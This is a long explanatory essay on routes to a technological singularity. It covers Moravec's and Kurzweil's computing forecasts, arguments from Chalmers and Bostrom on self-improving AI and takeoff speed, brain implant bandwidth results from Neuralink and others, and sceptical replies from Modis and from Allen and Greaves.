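Good's first step needs a machine that can at least match a person, and the roboticist Hans Moravec spent decades estimating what that would take. As a student in McCarthy's laboratory, he disagreed with his adviser. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that McCarthy thought existing computers were powerful enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". In the early 1970s Moravec tried to make a computer judge depth from a pair of images. The laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to do this in real time, and vision is only part of what a nervous system does.

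Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, an online preview, explains the method he settled on. It starts with the retina, whose job is well understood and resembles something robots already do:

- The retina processes about ten images a second, each with a million points, and detects an edge or a movement at each point.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
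- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 trillion instructions a second.

The last step is the weakest, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. By Moravec's figures, the brain has only about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons would cut the answer to one trillion. He scaled by volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

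He also compared his figure with Deep Blue, which played chess about as well as Kasparov with about a thirtieth of the computing power he attributed to a brain. That would fit his figure if Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured this efficiency, and a value ten times higher or lower would have looked just as plausible.

Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed grew a hundredfold. In 1974 he thought one trillion operations a second would be enough, and that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could achieve it in ten years by connecting a million of Intel's new chips. By the mid-1980s he had raised the figure to 10 trillion and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised it again, to 100 trillion, but computing costs had fallen faster than he expected, and he now predicted that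 a $1,000 machine would reach it by about 2030. If costs fall a hundredfold every decade, as he had found for transistors up to 1974, a hundredfold error moves the date by only ten years. The pessimists at the 1992 workshop that Vinge described thought computers might be ten billion times too weak. At the same rate, closing that gap would take about fifty years.

The hardware forecast has held up well. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, can do about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second. That speed alone did not make the card intelligent. The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, suspected that AI was a software problem requiring new insight, and Chalmers also thought software was the bigger bottleneck. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI programs tend to improve as fast as researchers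 get faster machines. Robotics researchers had been stuck at about a million instructions a second for decades, and when they got a hundred times that in the 1990s, robots began to drive long distances. On this view, researchers still have to find the algorithms, but they need faster hardware to do it.

### Yudkowsky's self-rewriting program

After giving up on hardware trends, Yudkowsky concentrated on software. In the early 2000s he described a "seed AI", a program that understands its own code well enough to improve it. He contrasted this with human history, in which people have improved their tools, methods and institutions while their brains have stayed much the same. A program that rewrites its own code changes the thing that does the improving, so each success affects every later attempt.

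Chalmers notes that such a program could start well below human level, as long as it could design something significantly better than itself. He gives the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machines" as a theoretical example, but adds that nobody had built one and that the practical obstacles were large. Humanity was still the clearest case of a system able to start the process.

In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that a loop of this kind would probably either die out quickly or run away. Steady growth would require diminishing returns of just the right strength, and he saw no reason to expect that. The growth model partly supports him, since growth is exponential only when p is exactly 1. But the boundary is much less sharp in practice than in the mathematics. With p at 0.9, 1 and 1.1, capability after ten years is 2.59, 2.72 and 2.87 times its starting level, and after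 fifty years even the slowest case has grown 58-fold. Someone living through those decades would see fast growth in all three cases, so a soft takeoff requires only that p be near 1.

### Chalmers's version, premise by premise

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, set out his argument as three premises to make clear what an opponent would have to deny. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades, which is cautious by the standards of the field. Each premise holds only if there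 are no "defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, so people with enough knowledge could simulate it closely. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and that people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had denied that an ordinary rule-following computer could do what a brain does. Chalmers replies that their objections rule out only certain kinds of machine. If the brain relies on unusual quantum processes, as Penrose believed, engineers could build something that uses them too. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which lets him set aside consciousness and understanding.

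AI's own record is a harder objection to answer. Every method had begun with optimistic predictions, often reasonable at the time, and ended in disappointment. Chalmers concedes that this should lower our confidence. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. The record was a good reason to distrust any predicted date, but it could not show that the goal was impossible, because human brains are physical systems that already have that level of intelligence.

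The second premise depends on the method people use to create AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if improving it yields more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level minds, but it isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't make the children cleverer. Simulating a brain has the same limitation, since a more accurate simulation is only a closer copy of the same person. Machine learning looks extendible, because researchers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Chalmers rejects as implausible the objection that human intelligence is already at or near the maximum, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach that limit.

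The third premise is Good's loop, and Chalmers openly states the premise that was missing from it. His "proportionality thesis" holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. In reply, he says that small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what people design, and he compares Turing, who helped to create the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. The example is weaker than it looks, because Turing was one of several people working towards the computer in the 1930s and 1940s, and we can infer little from a single success about whether the next step would have been easier.

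Chalmers's stronger defence is that the thesis need not hold for ever. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence and each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough. Muehlhauser (2012) answered the computer scientist Drew McDermott in the same way. McDermott had appealed to the widely held belief that some problems have solutions that computers can check easily but cannot find efficiently. Muehlhauser agreed that this is probably true, but said that an explosion requires only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms people, and such a program could still find some problems intractable.

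Good's second step is that designing machines is an intellectual task like any other. But a program could become very good at writing programs without getting better at anything else. To allow for this, Chalmers restates the argument without the word "intelligence". His version requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and some link between it and the abilities people care about. The link can be indirect, since a brilliant programmer with no gift for chemistry might still write a program that is good at chemistry.

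Good's machine surpasses "any man however clever", but it might still be a worse designer than the whole computer industry, since designing a modern computer has always taken thousands of people across many firms. The natural reply is to run thousands of copies of the machine, which is one reason copying matters so much to this side of the argument.

Chalmers thought that motives were the most likely obstacle to the process. People might decide against building AI+, or the first such machine might have no reason to build a rival that would surpass it. One machine that valued making better machines would be enough to continue the process, but any earlier machines might prevent it from doing so. Competition, however, encourages people to build smarter machines. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* predicts that rival governments and companies will design ever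 smarter machines, each for its own gain.

### Bostrom on the speed of takeoff

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, discussed timing in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Brundage (2015), reviewing it for the journal *Futures*, found it much clearer and more rigorous than earlier writing on the subject. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group, summarises Bostrom's chapter on takeoff, the period between the first machine with human-level general intelligence and a radically superintelligent one. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one between minutes and days. Bostrom thought a moderate or fast takeoff likely, but did not rule out a slow one.

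In his model, the rate at which a system's intelligence changes equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The growth model above is a special case in which the machines supply all the effort themselves, so optimisation power rises in proportion to I. If recalcitrance is constant, p is 1. If it halves every time I doubles, p is 2, and if it rises with the square root of I, p is 0.5.

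At first, people do nearly all the work of improving an AI system. Bostrom calls the point at which the system does most of it the crossover, and the feedback becomes powerful only after that. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google as an example. Suppose Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster to use. If its employees spend half a per cent of their working time on searches, they save 0.05 per cent of that time, which speeds up the next improvement only by about as much. If Google's products did nearly everything its staff need, the same 10 per cent gain would make the company almost 10 per cent more productive, and it would have reached the crossover.

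Bostrom argues that a machine might improve quickly after reaching human level, partly because some easy gains might still be available to it. It could read the whole internet, or its owners could buy it far more hardware. A commenter on the reading-group notes asked why anyone would have left those gains unused until then, when reading more and running on more computers would already have helped a weaker system. The later history of language models supports this objection, since developers trained them on much of the web long before anyone claimed that they matched people. Another reader suggested that a program might suddenly acquire a crucial skill, but admitted that the jump would then need an explanation.

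Without those gains, the case for a fast takeoff depends on how soon machines take over their own improvement and whether they remain easy to improve afterwards. The notes concluded that the argument did not succeed. Hanson doubted that one project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, argued that slower processes would soon hold up faster thinking.

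### Why machines might outrun augmented people

Vinge thought that augmentation was the easier way to reach superhuman intelligence because it starts from a working human mind. People who expect machines to win can accept that. They argue that machines will pull ahead later, because a person with excellent tools still has a brain that nobody can copy, speed up or redesign.

Copying is the easiest of the three advantages to establish, because ordinary software can already be copied. Moravec observed in 1998 that animals learn individually, whereas engineers can copy what one robot has learned into another. Developers had spent months or years training the speech-recognition programs of the time, but every customer's copy came fully trained. He expected large computers at the factory to do the learning and pass the results on to cheap machines. An augmented engineer, by contrast, has to teach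 a new method to each colleague in turn, and what she knows is lost when she dies if she hasn't taught it to anyone.

The figures for speed are more striking, but they can mislead. *Superintelligence 5*, the same group's notes on Bostrom's previous chapter, reports that digital components could run ten million times as fast as neurons and send signals to one another about two million times as fast. A digital mind would not necessarily think millions of times faster than a person, because the brain makes up for slow parts by using an enormous number of them at once. This is why Good expected his machine to need so much parallelism. A computer with the power that Moravec attributed to a brain would think at about human speed. To think ten times faster it would need ten times the hardware, but its owner could buy more hardware, which isn't possible for a brain.

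The ability to edit digital minds would matter most for creating what Vinge called strongly superhuman minds. Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. The first does what a person does but faster, the second combines many smaller minds, and the third can do intellectual work that people cannot. Extra hardware could produce the first form and copying could produce the second, but the third probably requires a change in design. A programmer can alter a copy of a digital mind, test it and delete it if it turns out worse, without harming the original. Digital minds might also share memories directly, and could have dedicated software for subjects in which people have to rely on slow general reasoning, much as the human visual system is dedicated to sight.

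Bostrom expected most ways of improving people to become difficult sooner than improving machines would. Better health and diet have steeply diminishing returns. Drugs might offer some easy gains because researchers have paid them little attention. Genetic selection would become easier as the methods improved, but each generation of improved children would still have to grow up. If that takes twenty years, a century allows five rounds of improvement, while a software company can release a new version every few months.

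Chalmers reached a similar conclusion from the structure of the brain. He counted people with implants as a possible form of AI+, and thought they might well start an intelligence explosion by finding better enhancements than we could. But biological tissue limits their speed, and the brain's architecture may limit what they can understand. He suspected that eventually either the enhanced brain would dispense with its biological core or someone would design an entirely new kind of system.

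## The case for joining brains to machines

People who expect humans to merge with machines accept much of the case for thinking machines. They agree that computers improve faster than brains, and conclude that people should connect their brains to computers. Machine intelligence would then become part of the people who use it, so smarter people and thinking machines would no longer be separate routes to the singularity. Ray Kurzweil has developed the fullest theory of this position. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have each helped to found a company to pursue it.

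### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* presents a small model of his belief that each technological advance speeds up later ones. In the model, V is the computing power a dollar buys, and W is the stock of knowledge about how to build computers.

- Computers improve in proportion to that knowledge, so V = a × W.
- Better computers help people add to the knowledge, again in proportion, so dW/dt = b × V.
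- It follows that dV/dt = a × b × V, which is exponential growth.

This is the p = 1 case of the growth model above. Kurzweil then adds that spending on computers also grows exponentially, so each doubling of V takes less time than the last. Even this steeper curve is finite at every date, so the mathematics gives no reason to call any one moment the singularity.

The model assumes the proportionality that Good's argument left out, so the case for it rests on data. Kurzweil plotted the computing power that a dollar could buy from about 1900 and found a fairly smooth upward curve through five technologies: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology improved slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, which gave engineers reason to develop another. He therefore expects the growth to continue after Moore's law ends, since that law describes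 only integrated circuits. He also drew a much longer chart, from the origin of life to the computer, on which the gaps between milestones keep shrinking. That chart is weaker evidence, because people recall recent milestones in more detail.

### The dates 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that a computer will match human intelligence by 2029. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass a Turing test by then. A machine passes if judges who question it by text cannot tell it from a person.

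Kurzweil worked out the later date in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He estimated that a human brain could perform 10^16 calculations a second, and ten billion brains 10^26. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations a second. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, each year's purchases would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, so he set the singularity at 2045. He estimated that machines would match humanity's total capacity in the early 2030s, but he thought that too small a change to call the singularity.

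His price forecast is demanding. The 2022 graphics card described earlier offered about 5 × 10^13 operations a second per $1,000. To reach 10^26 by 2045, computing power per dollar would have to double about every seven months, compared with every 18 months at Moravec's rate of a hundredfold gain per decade.

*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps both dates but lowers the likely figure for a brain's capacity to 10^14, the same as Moravec's. This cuts the estimated capacity of all human brains a hundredfold, so the 2045 calculation now needs a doubling time of eight months. The book also puts more weight on the merger. In 2005 Kurzweil measured the singularity by the machines people would build in a single year, but in 2024 he described it as our own minds expanding by a factor of millions once they can run partly on something faster than living tissue.

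Kurzweil expects people to connect their brains to computers in the 2030s. In his theory, the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, is a hierarchy of pattern recognisers. Low levels detect edges and sounds, and higher levels deal with ideas such as irony. He argues that our ancestors gained language and art when their neocortex grew, but that the skull limits how much more can fit. Tiny robots would enter the brain through its capillaries and link the upper levels of the neocortex to further levels running in the cloud. The biological part would stay much the same while the cloud part kept growing, so most of a person's thinking would eventually take place outside the head, though Kurzweil believes they would still be the same person.

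No one has built such robots. In September, Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that Kurzweil had become an adviser to Subsense, which is developing a brain-computer interface made of nanoparticles that users would inhale through the nose.

### Musk's slow link and Altman's gradual merge

Musk has often said that people with phones are already cyborgs, with a digital layer on top of the brain's emotional and reasoning layers. He argues that information reaches the brain quickly through the eyes but leaves slowly through the thumbs. He founded Neuralink in 2016, and in a 2018 remark quoted in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), he said its long-term purpose was to build a high-bandwidth interface that would let people be "symbiotic with AI". He said of the existing link, "You just can't communicate through your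 fingers. It's just too slow." He hopes a faster one would keep people from falling behind AI.

The argument in Altman's blog post *The Merge* (2017) depends much less on hardware. He wrote that people in Silicon Valley liked to guess what year humans and machines would merge, with most guesses between 2025 and 2075. He was reporting other people's guesses, though Inc. Russia presents the range as his own forecast. He thought the merger had already begun, since phones direct what people do and social media feeds influence how they feel. It might continue through electrodes in the brain or through close friendship with a chatbot. He wrote that a merger was probably the best case, because two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict.

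If a friendship with a chatbot counts as a merger, then merging requires no new interface and is hard to distinguish from augmentation. Musk and Kurzweil make the stronger claim that a direct connection would let a person think with the machine. That claim depends on what information the connection can carry.

### What implants do for patients

Neuralink's device has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. A surgical robot inserts the threads into the motor cortex, the region that controls movement. When a user tries to move a hand, the electrodes pick up the activity of nearby neurons, and software uses it to move a cursor.

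The first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, is paralysed in all four limbs and received his implant in January 2024. Reuters reported that Neuralink had 21 trial participants worldwide on 28 January 2026, up from 12 the previous September. Basenor's blog article *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (2026) relays a post on X that put the number at 26 in June, but the company has not confirmed it.

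Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists one active trial for people with quadriplegia, another for people with severe speech impairment, and a planned trial for people with severe vision impairment. None would test the implant in healthy people. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), no health authority has approved any of the company's devices.

Neuralink scores cursor control in bits per second. The user clicks on one target square after another in a grid, and the score depends on the number of squares, the user's speed and the errors. A correct click on a 900-square grid conveys almost ten bits, because any of the squares could have been the target. In 2017, Stanford researchers published trials of earlier devices in which three patients reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*.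 ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* puts Arbaugh's early record, from March 2024, at 4.61.

In October 2026 Neuralink announced a record score of 11.32, up from 10.39. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) points out that the figure comes from the company's own technical publication, and that laboratories use different tasks and scoring methods. Neuralink says an able-bodied person with a mouse scores 8 to 10, so the best patients have caught up with ordinary users on this one task.

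The same announcement also reported a reduction in calibration time, which is more valuable for daily use. Brain signals drift over time, so participants had been spending an average of about 55 minutes a week recalibrating the software. Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings, which cut calibration for some users from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week.

Other implants produce text. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a system that decodes attempted finger movements as keystrokes and corrects the result with a language model. The faster of the two participants typed 22 words a minute, with a word error rate of 1.6 per cent. Neuralink says some of its participants have reached 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026)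 says the company is aiming for 140 words a minute in its speech trial. One participant in that trial, Kenneth Shock, has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. The system reads signals from the brain areas that control his mouth, tongue and vocal cords, and a computer speaks the words in a copy of his voice. Ta Nea's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026) says Neuralink still has to improve speed and accuracy.

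Even a few words a minute from a brain implant can greatly help someone who cannot speak or move. An implant for healthy people would have to outperform their hands and voice by enough to justify brain surgery.

### Reading the brain without surgery

Altman's company, Merge Labs, hopes to avoid electrodes. It announced its first funding in January 2026, with OpenAI as the largest backer. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* gives the total as $252 million and says OpenAI's share is unknown. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, attributes about $250 million to OpenAI alone, but that is probably the size of the whole round, since it would leave almost nothing for the other backers.

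Merge Labs plans to exchange signals with neurons through molecules and ultrasound, and says it wants to reach billions of them. Established ultrasound methods for imaging brain activity track blood flow, which takes a second or more to respond to neurons that fire in milliseconds. The company therefore needs new science before it can offer a fast link. Other companies are also trying ultrasound on a smaller scale. Constantin (2026) reported in *The pieces are finally in place* that Bridge Neurotech had raised $13.5 million to read the brain by ultrasound without surgery.

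Researchers have already turned brain recordings made without surgery into text, with severe limits. Tang and colleagues (2023), at the University of Texas at Austin, had three people listen to stories for 16 hours each in an MRI scanner, which tracks blood flow. A language model generated sequences of words, a second model predicted the brain activity each sequence would cause, and the decoder kept the sequences whose predictions best matched the scan. It often recovered the gist of a new story but seldom the exact words. Blood flow takes about ten seconds to rise and fall, so a single image can reflect more than 20 words. The decoder also failed when people deliberately thought about something else.

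Lévy and colleagues (2025), at Meta, recorded a faster signal, the magnetic field around the head, while 35 volunteers typed sentences. Their program got 32 per cent of the characters wrong on average, and 19 per cent for the best participants. The scanner needs a shielded room. The experiment tested whether a machine could follow typing from outside the skull, and did not offer a faster way to write, since the volunteers were already using a keyboard. Facebook, as Meta was then called, had set out in 2017 to let people type 100 words a minute from brain signals without surgery, but gave up in 2021.

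### The bandwidth argument in numbers

To compare these channels, we need to know how much information text carries. The 26 letters would carry 4.7 bits each if they were equally likely and independent. English is far more predictable, and *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives the usual range as 1 to 1.5 bits a letter. At 60 five-letter words a minute, a typist produces five letters a second, or about 5 to 7.5 bits a second. The table uses one bit a letter throughout.

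| Channel | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary typing | 60 | 5 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 |
| Speech in a lecture | 160 | 13 |
| Typing implant (Brown University) | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink, imagined finger movements | 40 | 3.3 |
| Speech implant of 2023 | 62 | 5.2 |
| Neuralink's target for speech | 140 | 12 |

Neuralink's cursor record of 11.32 bits a second does not belong in this table, because it was measured with random targets, while the letters in a sentence are partly predictable. If a user could keep up that score while picking from 27 keys (the letters and a space), each choice would count for 4.75 bits, so the user would make about 2.4 choices a second. English carries only about one bit per character, so the user would convey about 2.4 bits a second.

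In 1993 Vinge thought that a direct link of even 100 bits a second would be very useful to stroke patients. That is about nine times the cursor record, and patients have already found much slower links worth having. His other figure, one megabit a second, was for sending information into the brain through the optic nerve. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve can carry up to 100 megabits a second, so such a link would supply far less than a healthy eye does, although it would be a great deal to someone who is blind.

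After Neuralink's second implant in 2024, Musk predicted that its users would beat the world record "by orders of magnitude". In the two and a half years after Arbaugh's early score, the record rose by a factor of about 2.5.

### Ten bits a second

Musk's argument depends on people being able to think faster than they can type. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, doubt that they can. They collected measurements of human performance made over almost a century and found that people act on roughly 10 bits of information a second, whatever the task. To calculate this rate, they counted the outcomes a person could choose between in a given time, ignoring variations that make no difference, such as how hard a typist strikes a key.

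Their most telling example is blindfolded speedcubing, in which a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so a player who studies it for 5.5 seconds absorbs 65 bits at about 12 bits a second. The hands do almost nothing during those seconds, yet the rate is close to an expert typist's. Players also tend to spend about as long studying the cube as turning it. If slow movement were the main limit, studying should take much less time than turning.

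Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the feeling that we have far more to express than we can get out. We could do any of a thousand things in the next second, so we feel as if we could do them all. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk use a telephone instead of an implant, because they predict that he would communicate through the implant at about 10 bits a second.

Ten bits a second is a rough average. The paper's table runs from about 5 for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. It gives 39 for speech in 17 languages but 13 for listening to English, mainly because the speech estimate was based on how predictable each syllable was from the one before it, without the wider context. A better interface might therefore offer a healthy person a few times the speed of typing, but it would also have to beat dictation, which needs no surgery.

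### Replies to the ten-bit limit

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, quoted in the New York Times (Zimmer, 2024), objects that the estimate leaves out the signals people use without thinking to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including those, he says, would make the rate vastly higher. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a later comment in which he and Pruszynski argued that the unconscious control of movement carries most of a person's information. A direct link might use some of that information to control a robotic body. But Sauerbrei found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight", and Musk's argument is about conscious tasks.

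Matt Angle, who has a commercial interest in the question because his company Paradromics makes brain implants, accepts that decisions are slow but still wants high-bandwidth implants. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he compares an implant to a speed camera. A number plate holds only a few characters, but the camera needs a sharp picture to read them, and an implant likewise has to record many neurons to find out what a person has decided. He also argues that people care about more than decisions. In an imaginary carnival game, a player shoots a basketball at the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and at the right hoop when it shows a dog. A paralysed player could make each one-bit choice by telling a robot "left" or "right", but would miss the throwing and most of the fun. This is a good reason to build better implants for patients, but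 it doesn't show that healthy people would think faster with one.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is more open to Musk's argument. The existing measurements all come from people using natural bodies, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the head. Jiang treats the size of that stream as an open question, but he expects diminishing returns. An implant might detect a word that the user has only considered, or an action that the user is about to cancel. The user would still have to recognise and approve it before it counted as communication, and people can approve things only so fast. Jiang is also sceptical about loading skills into the brain, because a pattern copied from one pianist's cortex would have to fit another person's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes.

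A better defence of the merger gives up the claim about speed. The limit of ten bits a second restricts how fast people make choices but has little bearing on how good those choices are. A chess player usually has about 30 legal moves, so a move carries around five bits whether a beginner or Deep Blue chooses it. A person joined to a powerful computer could therefore act far more intelligently without acting any faster. But a chess player can get the same benefit by reading the computer's move off a screen. The arrangement would count as a merger only if the person shared in the thinking that produced the move.

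The two halves of the brain already cooperate in this way, through about 200 million nerve fibres. Zheng and Meister estimate that a typical neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits a second. At that rate the fibres could carry up to two billion bits a second, even though a person types at only ten bits a second. So slow behaviour does not show that a high-capacity internal link would be useless. By the same rough estimate, an implant whose 1,024 electrodes each picked up one neuron would carry about 10,000 bits a second. Nobody knows whether an adult brain could learn to use an implant with much higher capacity as part of itself. Vinge thought that adding a fast connection to the brain's existing pathways would be vastly harder than replacing one of them. He suggested putting the electrodes in place while the brain was still forming, and trying this first in animal embryos.

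## The case that neither route leads to a singularity

Every route described so far depends on greater intelligence changing the world very quickly. Technical sceptics dispute this for different reasons. Some think that any growth in intelligence must slow down, in people or machines. Others expect very intelligent machines but doubt that they could keep improving themselves. Still others think society would take decades to make use of such machines.

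### Growth that levels off

Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes forecasts for businesses, argues that nothing grows exponentially for long. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, describes growth with the logistic curve, or S-curve. Its rate of growth depends both on how much has already grown and on how much room is left, as with rabbits in a fenced field. The formula is

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

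where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the time at which growth is half complete and a is the steepness. In the early years the rabbits have used up almost none of the field, so the curve is nearly exponential.

The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and at first double every year.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 128 |
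| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,857 |

After five years the exponential and the S-curve differ by 3 per cent, which is less than the error in most measurements of technology. After ten years the exponential is twice as high. Raising the S-curve's ceiling a thousandfold only postpones the bend by ten years, and until then the bend is almost undetectable in the data. Modis met this problem when he fitted an S-curve to 2,000 years of world population. The fit gave a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people in the year 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent either way, although population growth had already slowed during the twentieth century.

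*There Will Be No Singularity* (Modis, 2011) claims that any trend now approaching an explosive stage can grow only seven to ten times larger. The factor of seven comes from comparing growth that has a ceiling with exponential growth. When the first reaches 13 per cent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15 per cent higher, and the difference becomes hard to overlook. The factor of ten comes from an analogy with a seedling, which is easy for a rabbit to eat until it reaches a tenth of its final height. Modis thinks that a process below a tenth of its ceiling likewise cannot seriously affect society.

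The first figure is a minimum, since a trend that has not yet slowed could still grow by any amount. Only the seedling gives a maximum, and computer chips are a counterexample. Intel's Pentium had 3.1 million transistors in 1993, when personal computers were already changing office work. Apple's M1 Max had 57 billion in 2021, about 18,000 times as many.

The M1 Max also exceeded a limit that Modis set in 2012, when he expected transistor counts to double at most three more times. The newest chip he considered, Intel's Poulson, had 3.1 billion transistors, so his limit was about 25 billion. He also thought internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72 per cent of the population, and would stop at 33 per cent outside the United States and the European Union until a later wave of growth. By 2022 the International Telecommunication Union counted 5.3 billion users, two-thirds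 of the world's population.

These failures don't refute Modis's general point that exponential trends end, which Kurzweil accepts. In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil says that new computing technologies will keep replacing those that level off, and that physics allows a further improvement by a factor of trillions. Modis answers that a chain of S-curves forms a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. They disagree about how high that ceiling is, which no one can determine from early data. Vinge, whose reply is also printed there, asks only whether computing and software will reach the level needed for superhuman intelligence, whatever happens after that.

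Modis also tested acceleration against a list of milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, that he had compiled and Kurzweil had used in his book. An exponential fit put the next three milestones at about 2009, 2015 and 2018, while an S-curve put the next one at 2033. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reports that none of the three arrived. This is fair evidence against that exponential, but Modis decides what counts as a milestone, and someone else might have counted the smartphone or deep learning. He suggests that the 2033 milestone, only four years after Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, could be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and biology.

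Eden found another objection powerful. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts that change is accelerating and that superintelligence may come, but he argues that on a cosmic scale it would be one more step towards complexity rather than a special break. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was also a small event on that scale.

### The complexity brake

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) considered futures in which he was wrong, possibly because people never worked out how to write the software. Four years later, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued for expecting this in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an article for MIT Technology Review.

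According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these likely by 2045. Efforts to understand the brain face what they called a "complexity brake". The deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, so each further advance takes more work. Copying the brain would not avoid the problem. In an example that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes, they point out that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because you also have to know how the parts work together.

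Kurzweil answered in the same magazine that the brain's design is much simpler than the brain. He had already made this case to Kevin Kelly in 2006, in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, where he says that the genome contains the design and comes to between 30 and 100 million bytes without its repetitions. This figure is a useful limit on how much information evolution had to supply. It is a much weaker guide to how long scientists will need to decode that information, since a short program can be very hard to understand, and a genome does nothing without a cell to read it.

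Kurzweil also denies that software lags behind hardware. His best example is a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute. Faster processors made the solution about 1,000 times faster and better algorithms made it about 43,000 times faster, so the algorithms alone doubled the speed about once a year. But the answer to the problem was the same in both years, and finding a known kind of answer faster is easier than writing a program that can do something new.

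Cannon (2011) gave a simpler reply that turned out to be better. He argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that engineers can build systems they do not understand. He had brain scanning in mind, but large language models are a clearer case. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts text well, but they still cannot explain in detail how it reaches its answers. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, and building them did not require a theory of the brain. The result greatly weakens the claim that progress must wait for neuroscience, although a gold-medal score in mathematics is not human-level intelligence in every area.

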